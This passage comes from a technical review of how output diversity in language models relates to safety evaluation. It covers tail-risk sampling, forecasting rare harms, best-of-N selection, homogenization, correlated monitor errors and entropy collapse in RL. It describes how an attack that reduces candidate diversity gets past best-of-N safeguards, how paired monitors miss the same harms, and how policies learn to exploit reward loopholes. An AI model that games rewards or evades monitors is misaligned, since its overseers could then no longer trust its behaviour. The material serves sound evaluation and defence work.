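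Larsen's figures at temperature zero are higher, partly because they come from five runs and three possible labels instead of two runs and two labels. The judge also contributed by labelling identical answers inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and the judge's labels differed for nine of those prompts. For Llama, this happened for one prompt in 643. Judging some identical answers twice is an easy way to measure this error.

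A larger problem is that the greedy answer may not represent what users will see. *Beyond the Singular* compared greedy decoding with 50 sampled answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. On the reasoning test MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and 29.0% with sampling. On IFEval, it scored 74.5% with greedy decoding and 71.1% with sampling. Greedy decoding can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is in use, and repeating the greedy run will not correct the difference.

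### Ten thousand answers to each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm a greedy test can miss. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and added no wording designed to defeat the models' safeguards. Each of five models gave one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 sampled answers at a temperature of 1. A model trained for the purpose scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

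| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tied under greedy decoding but were ten points apart after 10,000 samples. The researchers report that Llama initially answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen, but that the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request. Phi-4 was also close to both under greedy decoding but far safer than either in the larger test.

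With so many answers, even rare false alarms by the judge could inflate the last column. Olmo's result suggests that they were very uncommon, at least on Olmo's refusals. A false alarm rate of 2 in 100,000 would explain all of its 17.9%, so the judge's actual rate can't be much higher. The judge may have made more mistakes on models whose answers were less clear-cut.

The last column counts a request once whether 1 of its 10,000 answers was harmful or 5,000 were, so it is not a harm rate either. To predict how many harmful answers users will receive, a developer needs the average per-prompt risk, weighted by how often users send each kind of prompt.

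### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating and judging over three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a variant of the model that is more prone to harm, then correct for how much more likely the variant was than the original model to give each answer.

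Let p(y) be the probability of answer y under the model being tested and q(y) its probability under the variant. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. With k answers drawn from the variant, the estimated risk is

(1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ)

Suppose the variant gives a certain harmful answer once in 50 draws, and the tested model gives it once in 50,000. The answer's weight is (1/50,000)/(1/50) = 0.001, so each appearance counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. If 100 of 500 answers from the variant are harmful and all have this weight, the estimated risk is 100 × 0.001/500 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the tested model would have only about a 10% chance of including any harmful ones.

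Real weights vary widely, because each is a product of probability ratios for hundreds of tokens. In this example, one more harmful answer with a weight of 1 would make the estimate about eleven times as large. Developers should therefore check how much of the total comes from the few largest weights. The estimate will usually be too low if the variant almost never gives some kind of harmful answer that the tested model does give, and this error is harder to notice.

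In tests on the same 313 requests, results from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers estimated that weighting reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. The method also estimated rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination at least as accurately as ordinary sampling, with a greater advantage for the rarer behaviour.

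The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it didn't test the method on the rarest risks. Estimates from ordinary sampling are also imprecise when harm is rare. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a risk from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

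### Small changes in wording

Importance sampling made it practical to test many versions of each request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The new wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen 2.5 7B had an estimated risk of 0.02%, but the riskiest rewrite raised it to 45%. For Phi-4, the estimated risk on the same question rose from under one in a million to 19%.

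These are the most harmful of 25 versions, so a typical rewrite changes the risk less. Still, someone who draws 10,000 answers to a single wording may learn very little about the risk from the wordings users will choose. Versions of a harmful request seem less alike than Qiu's versions of a maths problem, so adding them to a test may be more useful than the maths results suggest. A developer can check this by estimating the correlation within each request separately.

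The researchers used the spread of risks across tested prompts to predict the risk from new ones. If a share s of tested prompts has a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is 1%, the chance for 100 new prompts is 63%. Predictions from 30% of the rewrites matched results for the remaining 70% well. But if no tested prompt exceeds the threshold, s is zero, so the predicted chance is also zero no matter how many prompts users will send.

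### Forecasting risks beyond the test set

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this problem by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a test. Q(n) is the risk level that only one prompt in n reaches. They assume that, for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. To estimate this factor, they convert each of the ten highest risks p to −ln(−ln p), plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts with a higher risk, and fit a straight line.

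Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that one in 100 has a risk of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 0.1%. From the first figure to the second, −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives a forecast for 100,000 prompts.

| Share of prompts | −ln Q | Risk that this share reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
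| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% (forecast) |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. It holds only if the risks have a suitable distribution and the ten highest are far enough into its tail. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. That assumption would fail if users invented a new kind of attack after release, or kept rewording a request until it worked.

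To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the risks was too low 72% of the time.

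These forecasts are useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but they are not precise. They were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of the tests measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

### Choosing settings for the intended deployment

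The evaluation should use the temperature, top-p and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) that users will encounter. If customers can change the temperature, the developer should test several values from the permitted range and report each result separately. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that errors from the choice of prompts and from random answers average out as a test grows, but the effect of a fixed temperature or scoring method does not, so more samples can't make up for testing at the wrong settings. Greedy decoding is appropriate for the main result only if the product will use it.

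The prompts should come from as many independent sources as possible, in roughly the proportions expected in use, with several wordings of the important requests. Developers need the average risk to estimate harm in ordinary use, but the riskiest individual prompts matter more if the concern is a user who retries one request until it works.

A pilot with two or three answers per prompt can then show how to divide the budget. Suppose 200 independent prompts receive three answers each. Six prompts each give three harmful answers, another six each give one, and the other 188 give none, so the harm rate is 4%.

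For a prompt with k answers and an observed harm rate r, the estimated variance of the answers is r(1 − r) · k/(k − 1). The average of this value over all prompts estimates the variance within prompts, which is 0.01 here. The variance of the 200 observed rates is about 0.032, which includes a third of 0.01 due to randomness in the answers. Subtracting that part gives an estimate of about 0.029 for the variance between prompts, so ρ is about 0.74.

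If adding a prompt costs c_p, and generating and judging an answer costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues show that the most efficient number of answers per prompt is

√[(variance within prompts × c_p)/(variance between prompts × c_g)]

If a new prompt costs as much as ten answers, the result is 1.9, so two answers per prompt is about right. The table shows what is needed to reach a standard error of one percentage point, with costs given as multiples of the cost of one answer.

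| Answers per prompt | Prompts needed | Total answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 | 386 | 4,246 |
| 2 | 336 | 672 | 4,032 |
| 10 | 296 | 2,960 | 5,920 |

Using one answer per prompt costs only slightly more than using two, but ρ can't be estimated from single answers. If new prompts were ten times as expensive, about six answers per prompt would be best.

The pilot can't settle the question when harmful answers are very rare. If it produces none, both variances are zero, and the developer should use the rule of three, counting each independent prompt once. The developer should then compare the resulting bound with the expected number of requests. To support a claim of at most ten harmful answers per million requests, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless answers to independently chosen prompts. When that is too expensive, importance sampling is the better option for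 anyone with access to the weights. A search for varied failures can provide examples of harm but not an estimate of its rate.

The pilot needs repeating after any training stage that changes the diversity of the model's answers. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, ten answers to one prompt become equivalent to about 1.1 independent samples instead of about 2.7, so an evaluation of the same size will give a much less precise result.

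## Deciding where to preserve diversity and where to suppress it

Developers can change a policy's diversity as well as measure it, so they need to know when a change would make the policy safer. A diversity score can't settle this, because diversity and harm can move independently. Consider four policies that answer the same harmful request:

- Policy A gives one stock refusal 99.9% of the time and one harmful answer the rest of the time.
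- Policy B chooses evenly among a hundred wordings of a refusal.
- Policy C always gives the same harmful answer.
- Policy D chooses evenly among a hundred different harmful answers.

The effective number of texts in the table is the Vendi score of a very large sample, if any two different texts count as unrelated.

| Policy | Effective number of texts | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|
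| A | 1.01 | 1,000 |
| B | 100 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| D | 100 | 1,000,000 |

C is a thousand times as harmful as A, although the two are almost equally uniform. B and D are equally varied, but only D is harmful. A measure based on meaning would separate B from D, but it would also count B's hundred refusals as roughly one answer and so put B level with C.

A fall in diversity also doesn't show how risk has changed. If B always words its refusal the same way, it loses 99% of its effective texts and remains harmless. Its score would fall by the same amount if it always gave C's answer instead, but its risk would rise from 0 to 100%. Anyone arguing for more or less diversity therefore has to explain which answers the policy would gain or lose, and why that matters.

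### Varied answers when the reward is uncertain

A developer who knows exactly how good each answer is has no reason to train a policy to vary its answers. A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of its answers' rewards, so no mixture can beat the best single answer. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) argues that varied behaviour becomes rational when the reward is uncertain. The reward may be uncertain because a prompt leaves the user's preferences open, or because a reward model only approximates what people want.

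Uncertainty about the reward function is not enough by itself, because averaging the possible rewards produces another single reward. The ROSA method therefore also scores answers in sets. It draws n answers, finds the highest reward in the set under each possible reward function, and averages those maxima.

Suppose half of users want a short explanation and half want a detailed one, and an answer earns 1 if it is the kind the user wants and 0 otherwise. If the policy gives the short answer with probability p, the score for sets of two is

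1 − ½(1 − p)² − ½p²

When users are equally likely to want either of two answers, a set of two sampled answers includes the one the user wants with probability 0.5 if the policy always gives the same answer and 0.75 if it gives each half the time. The researchers prove more generally that if m reward functions are equally likely and each approves a different answer, the best policy gives each approved answer with probability 1/m, for any set size of two or more. If the reward functions are not equally likely, the best mixture depends on the set size. For example, if 70% of users want the short answer, the policy should give it 70% of the time for sets of two and about 60% of the time for sets of three.

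ROSA has a safety advantage over an entropy bonus, the usual way to keep a policy varied. The best policy under an entropy bonus gives some probability to every answer, however bad, whereas ROSA's best policy, in the setting of the proof, gives no probability to answers that none of the reward functions rate as acceptable.

To test ROSA with unreliable rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on maths problems with a panel of eight judges. Depending on the setup, six, three or one of the judges rewarded the correct answer, and the training algorithm had no information about which ones. ROSA handled the noise better than ordinary reinforcement learning and two methods that lower the reward when judges disagree. In another experiment, four reward functions each gave higher rewards to correct answers in a different length range. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between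 400 and 1,600 characters long, while ROSA covered all four ranges with no loss of accuracy.

These results depend on scoring the best answer in a set, but most users see only one answer. If 70% of users want a short explanation and 30% want a longer one, a policy that always gives the short one satisfies 70% of them, while a policy that gives the short one 70% of the time and the longer one 30% of the time satisfies only 58%. ROSA is therefore better suited to searching for solutions, or to products that show several suggestions, than to ordinary chat.

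When the concern is harm, the worst answer in a set matters more than the best. Suppose ten answers look equally acceptable, but each has an independent 5% chance of containing an unnoticed danger. A policy that always gives the same answer has a 5% chance of endangering every user, while one that rotates through all ten has a 40% chance of endangering some users, usually about a tenth of them. Users receive the same expected number of dangerous answers under both policies. The varied policy is better if a few early cases would let the developer fix the problem, and the uniform one is better if even a single case would be a disaster. A single answer is also easier for experts to check in advance.

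Reward uncertainty is no reason to vary a model's decision about whether to give out weapon instructions, because nobody is uncertain about what that decision should be.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can improve answers without further training by using more computation on each request, an approach called test-time scaling. In its simplest form, best-of-N, the model writes N candidate answers and a reward model selects one, which helps only if the candidates differ.

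The selector determines whether varied candidates make the selected answer safer. The table assumes that each of eight candidates has a 10% chance of being harmful, and that the selector always picks the kind of answer it favours if one is available.

| The selector favours | Harmful result from eight independent candidates | Harmful result from eight identical candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
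| Harmful answers | 57% | 10% |

Diverse outputs give a selector more to choose from, which helps if the selector is good and increases the danger if it is bad. A reward model that gives high scores to detailed, direct answers may be a bad selector when the request is harmful.

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2025) report in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that these systems become much more likely to give harmful answers when candidate diversity falls even slightly. Their stress test rewrites a harmful request over 25 rounds and keeps the versions that do best on two goals: making the candidate answers less varied in their mix of tokens, and making them resemble a fixed set of phrases in which a model agrees to help. The search starts with all the weight on resemblance and gradually shifts it to low diversity.

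The next table compares this test with AutoDAN, an earlier attack that ignores diversity, on systems that chose the best of eight candidates.

| Model | AutoDAN success rate | Stress test success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 46.5% |

The stress test did clearly better on two models and tied on the other two, where there was almost no room for improvement. Lower diversity could explain the advantage, but so could the movement towards the reference. Low diversity alone doesn't favour harm, since eight identical refusals would also minimise diversity. The reference gives the search its direction, and every version tested includes it. The variants change only how the weight shifts between the two goals, which made little difference.

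The best evidence for their explanation is that the last rounds reward low diversity almost exclusively. But by then the search has already selected requests that tend to elicit agreement, so the candidates may just be converging on the answers the reference favoured.

Nahin and colleagues also found strong negative correlations between entropy and the success rate, from −0.61 to −0.84 depending on the model. Both may have changed steadily over the rounds of the search, which would make them correlate even if entropy had no effect. Successful attacks lowered entropy by only 2% to 5% on average. The researchers calculated entropy from the pooled tokens of all the candidates, and a switch from refusing to complying would change that mix of tokens even if the answers became no more alike.

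Results with different numbers of candidates give mixed support to the diversity explanation. On Llama, the stress test and AutoDAN tied with two candidates, but the stress test led by about ten points with eight or 16. This fits the explanation, because two candidates have little variety to lose. On Gemma, however, the stress test already led by 20 points with two candidates. AutoDAN doesn't reduce diversity, yet it succeeded about as often against 16 candidates as against two, so the extra candidates evidently offered little protection.

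The selector sometimes mattered more. Two reward models trained with more attention to safety cut the stress test's success rate on Llama from 46.5% to 27% and 30%. On Gemma, one of them reduced it slightly and the other increased it. The success rates are approximate because the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was unhelpful.

A better experiment would run the search with each goal alone, with both, and with a reference made of refusals. If low diversity combined with refusals made the system safer, then safety would depend on the direction of the change. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* suggests in its lay summary that maintaining diversity may be important for keeping such systems safe. The current results show that best-of-N can fail under attack, but they don't establish that broader claim.

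### One viewpoint for everyone

A policy can also do harm across a population even when a safety judge would flag none of its answers. Dhingra describes how models can reduce groups to stereotypes, or erase them by writing about the majority whenever a prompt leaves the choice open. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* argues that this loss of diversity impoverishes everyone and should be a central concern in AI safety.

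The concern is greater for one model with many users than for one person with fixed opinions. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) point out that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. They collected 50 answers from each of 23 models to 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, and compared them with volunteers' answers to the same prompts.

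| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

This study adds the human comparison that the original *Artificial Hivemind* paper lacked. The gap between a single model and the volunteers remained when the researchers used two other embedding models, a simple count of shared character sequences, or answers cut to 500 characters. The length limit was an important check because the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers.

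The figure for different models is harder to interpret. In tests on other prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a similarity of 0.750 doesn't mean that two models had the same idea.

Parikh's one-word answers avoid this problem. When 105 models named a tree, 95% of their answers were "oak". A single answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of 96 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. Even models that didn't give the most common answer tended to agree on the next one. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were "mustard".

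A favourite tree is harmless, and none of these studies measured whether users' own views became narrower. Dierking and colleagues also accept that a narrow default can be useful when a model knows nothing about the user. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, as long as it changes the recipe once it learns the user is vegan. On this view, developers should worry less about a uniform default than about a model that can't depart from it.

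A policy can also represent many viewpoints without varying its answers, if each answer sets out several. For someone who asks a contested question once, such an answer is probably better than one giving a single viewpoint chosen at random. But a policy that always gave the same balanced answer would have a diversity score as low as one that always gave the same partisan answer.

A high diversity score doesn't show that a set of answers includes the viewpoints at risk of erasure. In Davey and colleagues' study, the smallest Gemma models appeared diverse in Japanese and Basque because they produced incoherent text. A developer concerned about erasure should decide which viewpoints the answers ought to include and count how often each appears.

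### Models that fail alike

When many people or institutions rely on similar models, their mistakes can coincide. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal argument to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the failures are correlated.

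The same problem affects a developer who uses one model to check another. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss a given harmful output 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, both miss it 8.2% of the time, so adding the second monitor only slightly reduces the original 10% miss rate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*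 (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

Shared errors can also bias an evaluation, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025), nine models judged answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

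Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, give the best reply to this evidence. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models get all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong. Each scores 50%, so if their errors were independent, their results would match on half the questions, but they match on every one. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty in two large sets of test results, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

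However, an analyst has to infer how hard the questions are from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement until they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that one can only measure monoculture relative to a chosen baseline and a chosen group of models.

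When a developer's two monitors miss the same harmful outputs, the immediate risk is the same whether the cause is similar training or outputs that are hard to recognise. A monitor from another company may help in the first case but probably not in the second. The most useful measurement is how often both monitors miss the same output in a labelled set of harmful outputs, which a diversity score for either model would not measure.

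Resampling one model is unlikely to replace a second model, since Davey and colleagues found less variety within one model than between models.

### Where answers should be uniform

The case for suppressing diversity is clearest for requests that a model should always refuse. Dhingra extends it to medicine, law and finance, where one wrong answer can cause serious harm and professional standards limit what counts as acceptable. Companies also want reproducible answers and treat a chatbot's inconsistent answers to the same question as a compliance failure. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that moves money or deletes files, since its owner needs to know what it will do in a given situation.

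Consistency helps only if the consistent behaviour is right, and Policy C's is not. A model can be consistently safe without giving uniform replies. It can withhold dangerous details every time and still respond to what the user needs, which Dhingra calls safe completion. Someone who asks about a dangerous dose of a drug might get any of several helpful replies, as long as none contains the dose.

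Narrowing a model's outputs in general also reduces harmful ones, but only where the most likely output is safe. Suppose a prompt has one harmless answer and one harmful one, and training squares their probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. A 10% chance of harm falls to 1.2%, but a 60% chance rises to 69%. Training that specifically targets harmful answers avoids this problem, and the diversity it removes is not worth preserving. Rarer harms are harder to measure, as the tail estimates for safety evaluations show, but that is a reason to test more, not to leave the harms more common.

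Predictable systems are easier to audit because an investigator who repeats a request gets the same answer the user got. But developers can get much of this benefit without uniform outputs by recording each prompt, answer and model version. Uniform answers to one wording of a request can also give false reassurance, since another wording may produce a very different answer. If a system is fully deterministic, an attack that works once will work every time for anyone who copies it.

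Some requests are hard to classify, such as a chemistry question that could come from a student or a poisoner. For these, a consistent partial answer, or a question about the user's purpose, would serve the student better and give the poisoner less than a mixture of refusals and full answers. Reward uncertainty might seem to justify the mixture, but users can try again. If a policy complies 20% of the time, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting the answer, while a student who asks once will probably get a refusal.

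### Different goals within one answer

The disagreement between the two sides shrinks once they specify the task. Dhingra's framework, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, names four contexts after how people judge variation in each:

- In creative work and brainstorming, variation is useful ("magic").
- In questions of fact and reasoning, it usually means that some answers are wrong ("madness").
- In safety, uniformity means that the model reliably respects its limits ("heaven").
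- In the representation of social groups, uniformity erases people ("sin").

A single request can belong to several contexts, and training for one affects the others. For instance, Dhingra cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalise African American English. The framework helps developers notice such conflicts, but Dhingra acknowledges that it has no rule for resolving them.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) specifies what should vary in each of eight types of task. For example, answers to a maths problem may use different methods but should reach the same result, while stories should differ in plot or setting, not just vocabulary. In a small study, 11 people judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Judgements by language models that were given a description of what should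 vary in each task had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority's judgements, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. The study covered only five prompts per type and left out maths problems with a single solution, because the participants lacked the training to judge them.

None of the eight types covers requests that a model should refuse. Safety also needs a distinction between three levels of variety:

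- **Wording** is how the answer expresses its content.
- **Content** is the facts, ideas, methods or options in the answer.
- **The safety verdict** is whether the model helps fully, helps in part or refuses, or whether an agent acts.

Developers can manage many of the conflicts, such as the one over advice on chronic pain, by first settling the verdict, such as whether to answer or refuse, and then allowing variety within it. An error in the verdict is then serious, because a model that wrongly refuses a request will refuse it every time. Developers therefore need to test for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

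The table applies these distinctions to Jain and colleagues' task types and to several cases from safety work. "Uniform" means the same across repeated samples and across rewordings of the request. "Free" means variety is neither a goal nor a problem.

| Type of task | Wording | Content | Safety verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | Free | Uniform | Uniform: answer |
| Maths or code with a checkable result | Free | Preserve different methods; keep the result uniform | Uniform: answer |
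| Random choice, or a question with many correct answers | Free | Preserve; match the target distribution if there is one | Uniform: answer |
| Explanation of history or society | Free | Preserve different perspectives; keep the facts uniform | Uniform: answer |
| Creative writing and brainstorming | Preserve | Preserve | Uniform limits on harmful material |
| Advice or opinion on a contested topic | Free | Preserve, across answers or within each one | Uniform, whichever side the user takes |
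| Medical, legal or financial advice | Free, except for required warnings | Preserve acceptable options; keep doses, rules and warnings uniform | Uniform |
| Request that the model should refuse | Free | Vary only the safe help on offer | Uniform: refuse |
| Request with an unclear purpose | Free | Vary only within the safe part of the answer | Uniform: help in part or ask about the purpose |
| High-stakes action by an agent | Uniform, so that records are easy to compare | Uniform for the same situation | Uniform: act only with the required approval |
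| Candidates for best-of-N selection | Free | Preserve, if tests show that the selector favours safe answers | Uniform: a harmful request should produce only safe candidates |
| Red-team attacks and reward model comparisons | Preserve | Preserve | Include both safe and harmful answers on purpose |
| Several monitors checking the same output | Free | Preserve different methods of detection | Should agree on clear cases and rarely miss the same harm |

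## Acting on a reading

When output diversity falls during a training run, a developer can carry on, change the training or return to an earlier checkpoint. The fall alone doesn't show which is right, because a policy that learns to solve a problem should stop giving some of its old answers.

### When falling entropy is a problem

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In the first version of the run, token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The agent's attempts at each question became more alike, and so did their rewards, which left GRPO with little training signal, and progress stalled. Only those two entropy values come from the training log. Verma interpolated the curve between them, so readers can't tell from it when the fall became harmful.

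No particular level of entropy marks a collapse. These values use natural logarithms, so if every answer had 100 tokens, the effective number of different texts would have fallen from e^18.8 (about 150 million) to e^7 (about 1,100), which still leaves plenty of room for rewording. Levels also vary between tasks. In another set of Verma's runs, with a different model and task, each run's highest sustained entropy was between 2.7 and 3.8.

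Entropy can also fall while a policy improves. In a later version of the search agent, entropy fell from about 0.73 towards 0.64, and between steps 500 and 750 the agent's accuracy rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. However, each set had only about 36 questions, so the agent answered just three more correctly on one set and two more on the other.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, propose an alarm that sounds only if entropy falls and progress stops. They trained a research agent that searches the web and inspects images. Let H(u) be its token entropy at update u and a(u) its average score for correct answers, both as moving averages over w updates. The alarm requires

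H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

for several checks in a row. The score leaves out bonuses and penalties for behaviour such as repeated searches, since a change in these could hide a plateau in correctness.

Suppose δ_H is 0.02 and δ_a is 0.01. If entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.27 while the score rises from 0.50 to 0.56, there is no alarm. If entropy then falls to 0.24 and the score reaches only 0.565, both conditions hold. The alarm sounds if they still hold at the next few checks.

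The developer should set the thresholds using a stretch of training that went well, which shows how much both averages fluctuate by chance. A plateau is hard to recognise with a small test. Verma gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 points for a score based on 36 questions and 4.4 points for one based on 500.

This alarm misses two kinds of failure. It won't go off if a policy has already collapsed and stays collapsed, because entropy is no longer falling. It also won't go off while a policy learns to exploit a loophole in the score, because the score keeps rising.

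A change in behaviour may give an earlier warning. In four of Verma's runs, all with the same kind of reward, the number of searches per question jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening once searches per question exceed 1.5 times their usual level, but calls this a rule of thumb.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

When the alarm triggers, Tang and colleagues restore the last checkpoint from before the collapse, including the optimiser's record of recent updates. They then cut the learning rate by a quarter and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus, which adds 0.005 times the token entropy to the training objective.

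They tested this once, on a 9-billion-parameter model. After they resumed from step 20, entropy eventually recovered and the agent scored higher on validation questions than it had in the original run. The test can't show which change helped, and nobody resumed from the same checkpoint with the old settings to check whether the gain could be due to chance. The limit on tool use in testing also matters. The final agent scored 42.3% in validation with up to 75 rounds of tool use, but 35.7% in the main evaluation with up to 50.

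Rolling back is still a sensible response to a real plateau. After the first five steps, generating the samples for one step took about 25 minutes on average, so continuing a stalled run wastes a lot of computation, while saving frequent checkpoints uses few resources by comparison. But safety results from the abandoned branch don't apply to the new one. The restored policy may still have harmful behaviour that later training had removed, and it may learn to exploit different loopholes as training continues.

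### Broadening the fine-tuning data

If the narrowing began in supervised fine-tuning, a rollback within reinforcement learning won't remove the cause. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether more varied fine-tuning examples help. They selected two sets of equal size from one pool of correct solutions, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and the other with similar sequences. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on each set, then gave both models the same reinforcement learning.

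On kinds of puzzle absent from the fine-tuning data, the model trained on varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more of the puzzles within eight attempts than the other model did. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and the reverse happened only 53 times. These results come from single runs, and the comparison set was deliberately narrow, so ordinary data would probably leave less room for improvement. But the method also beat random selection on three public datasets.

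A possible reason is that GRPO needs prompts that get both correct and wrong answers, and varied examples lead to more of them. Zhang and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, the varied model gave such mixed answers on 54.7% of prompts and the other model on 46.9%, a difference of five prompts out of 64. The varied model's average accuracy was slightly lower at that point, so a developer choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

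For safety, developers should remove solutions that passed the check by cheating before they select for variety. Selecting unusual solutions may also select these exploits, and even a small share of them can teach a policy to exploit its reward.

### Clipping and entropy terms

Training software often makes several updates from one batch of samples and uses clipping to limit how far they move each token's probability. With the common setting of 0.2, a rewarded token gets no further push once its probability is 20% above its value when the batch was sampled, and a penalised token gets none once its probability is 20% below. The upper limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens. A token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never does because its probability would have to exceed 100%.

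*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, provided the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token at a time. In the paper's experiments, entropy fell with equal upper and lower limits even when the rewards were random, so falling entropy is not evidence that a policy has learned anything.

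They also removed each limit in turn while training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths. The table shows averages over four benchmarks and three runs.

| Clipping | Solved within 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 20% | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems when given repeated attempts, without lowering average accuracy, but it made training less reliable. On the MATH500 benchmark, average accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.8%, and its standard deviation between runs rose from 2 to 11 points.

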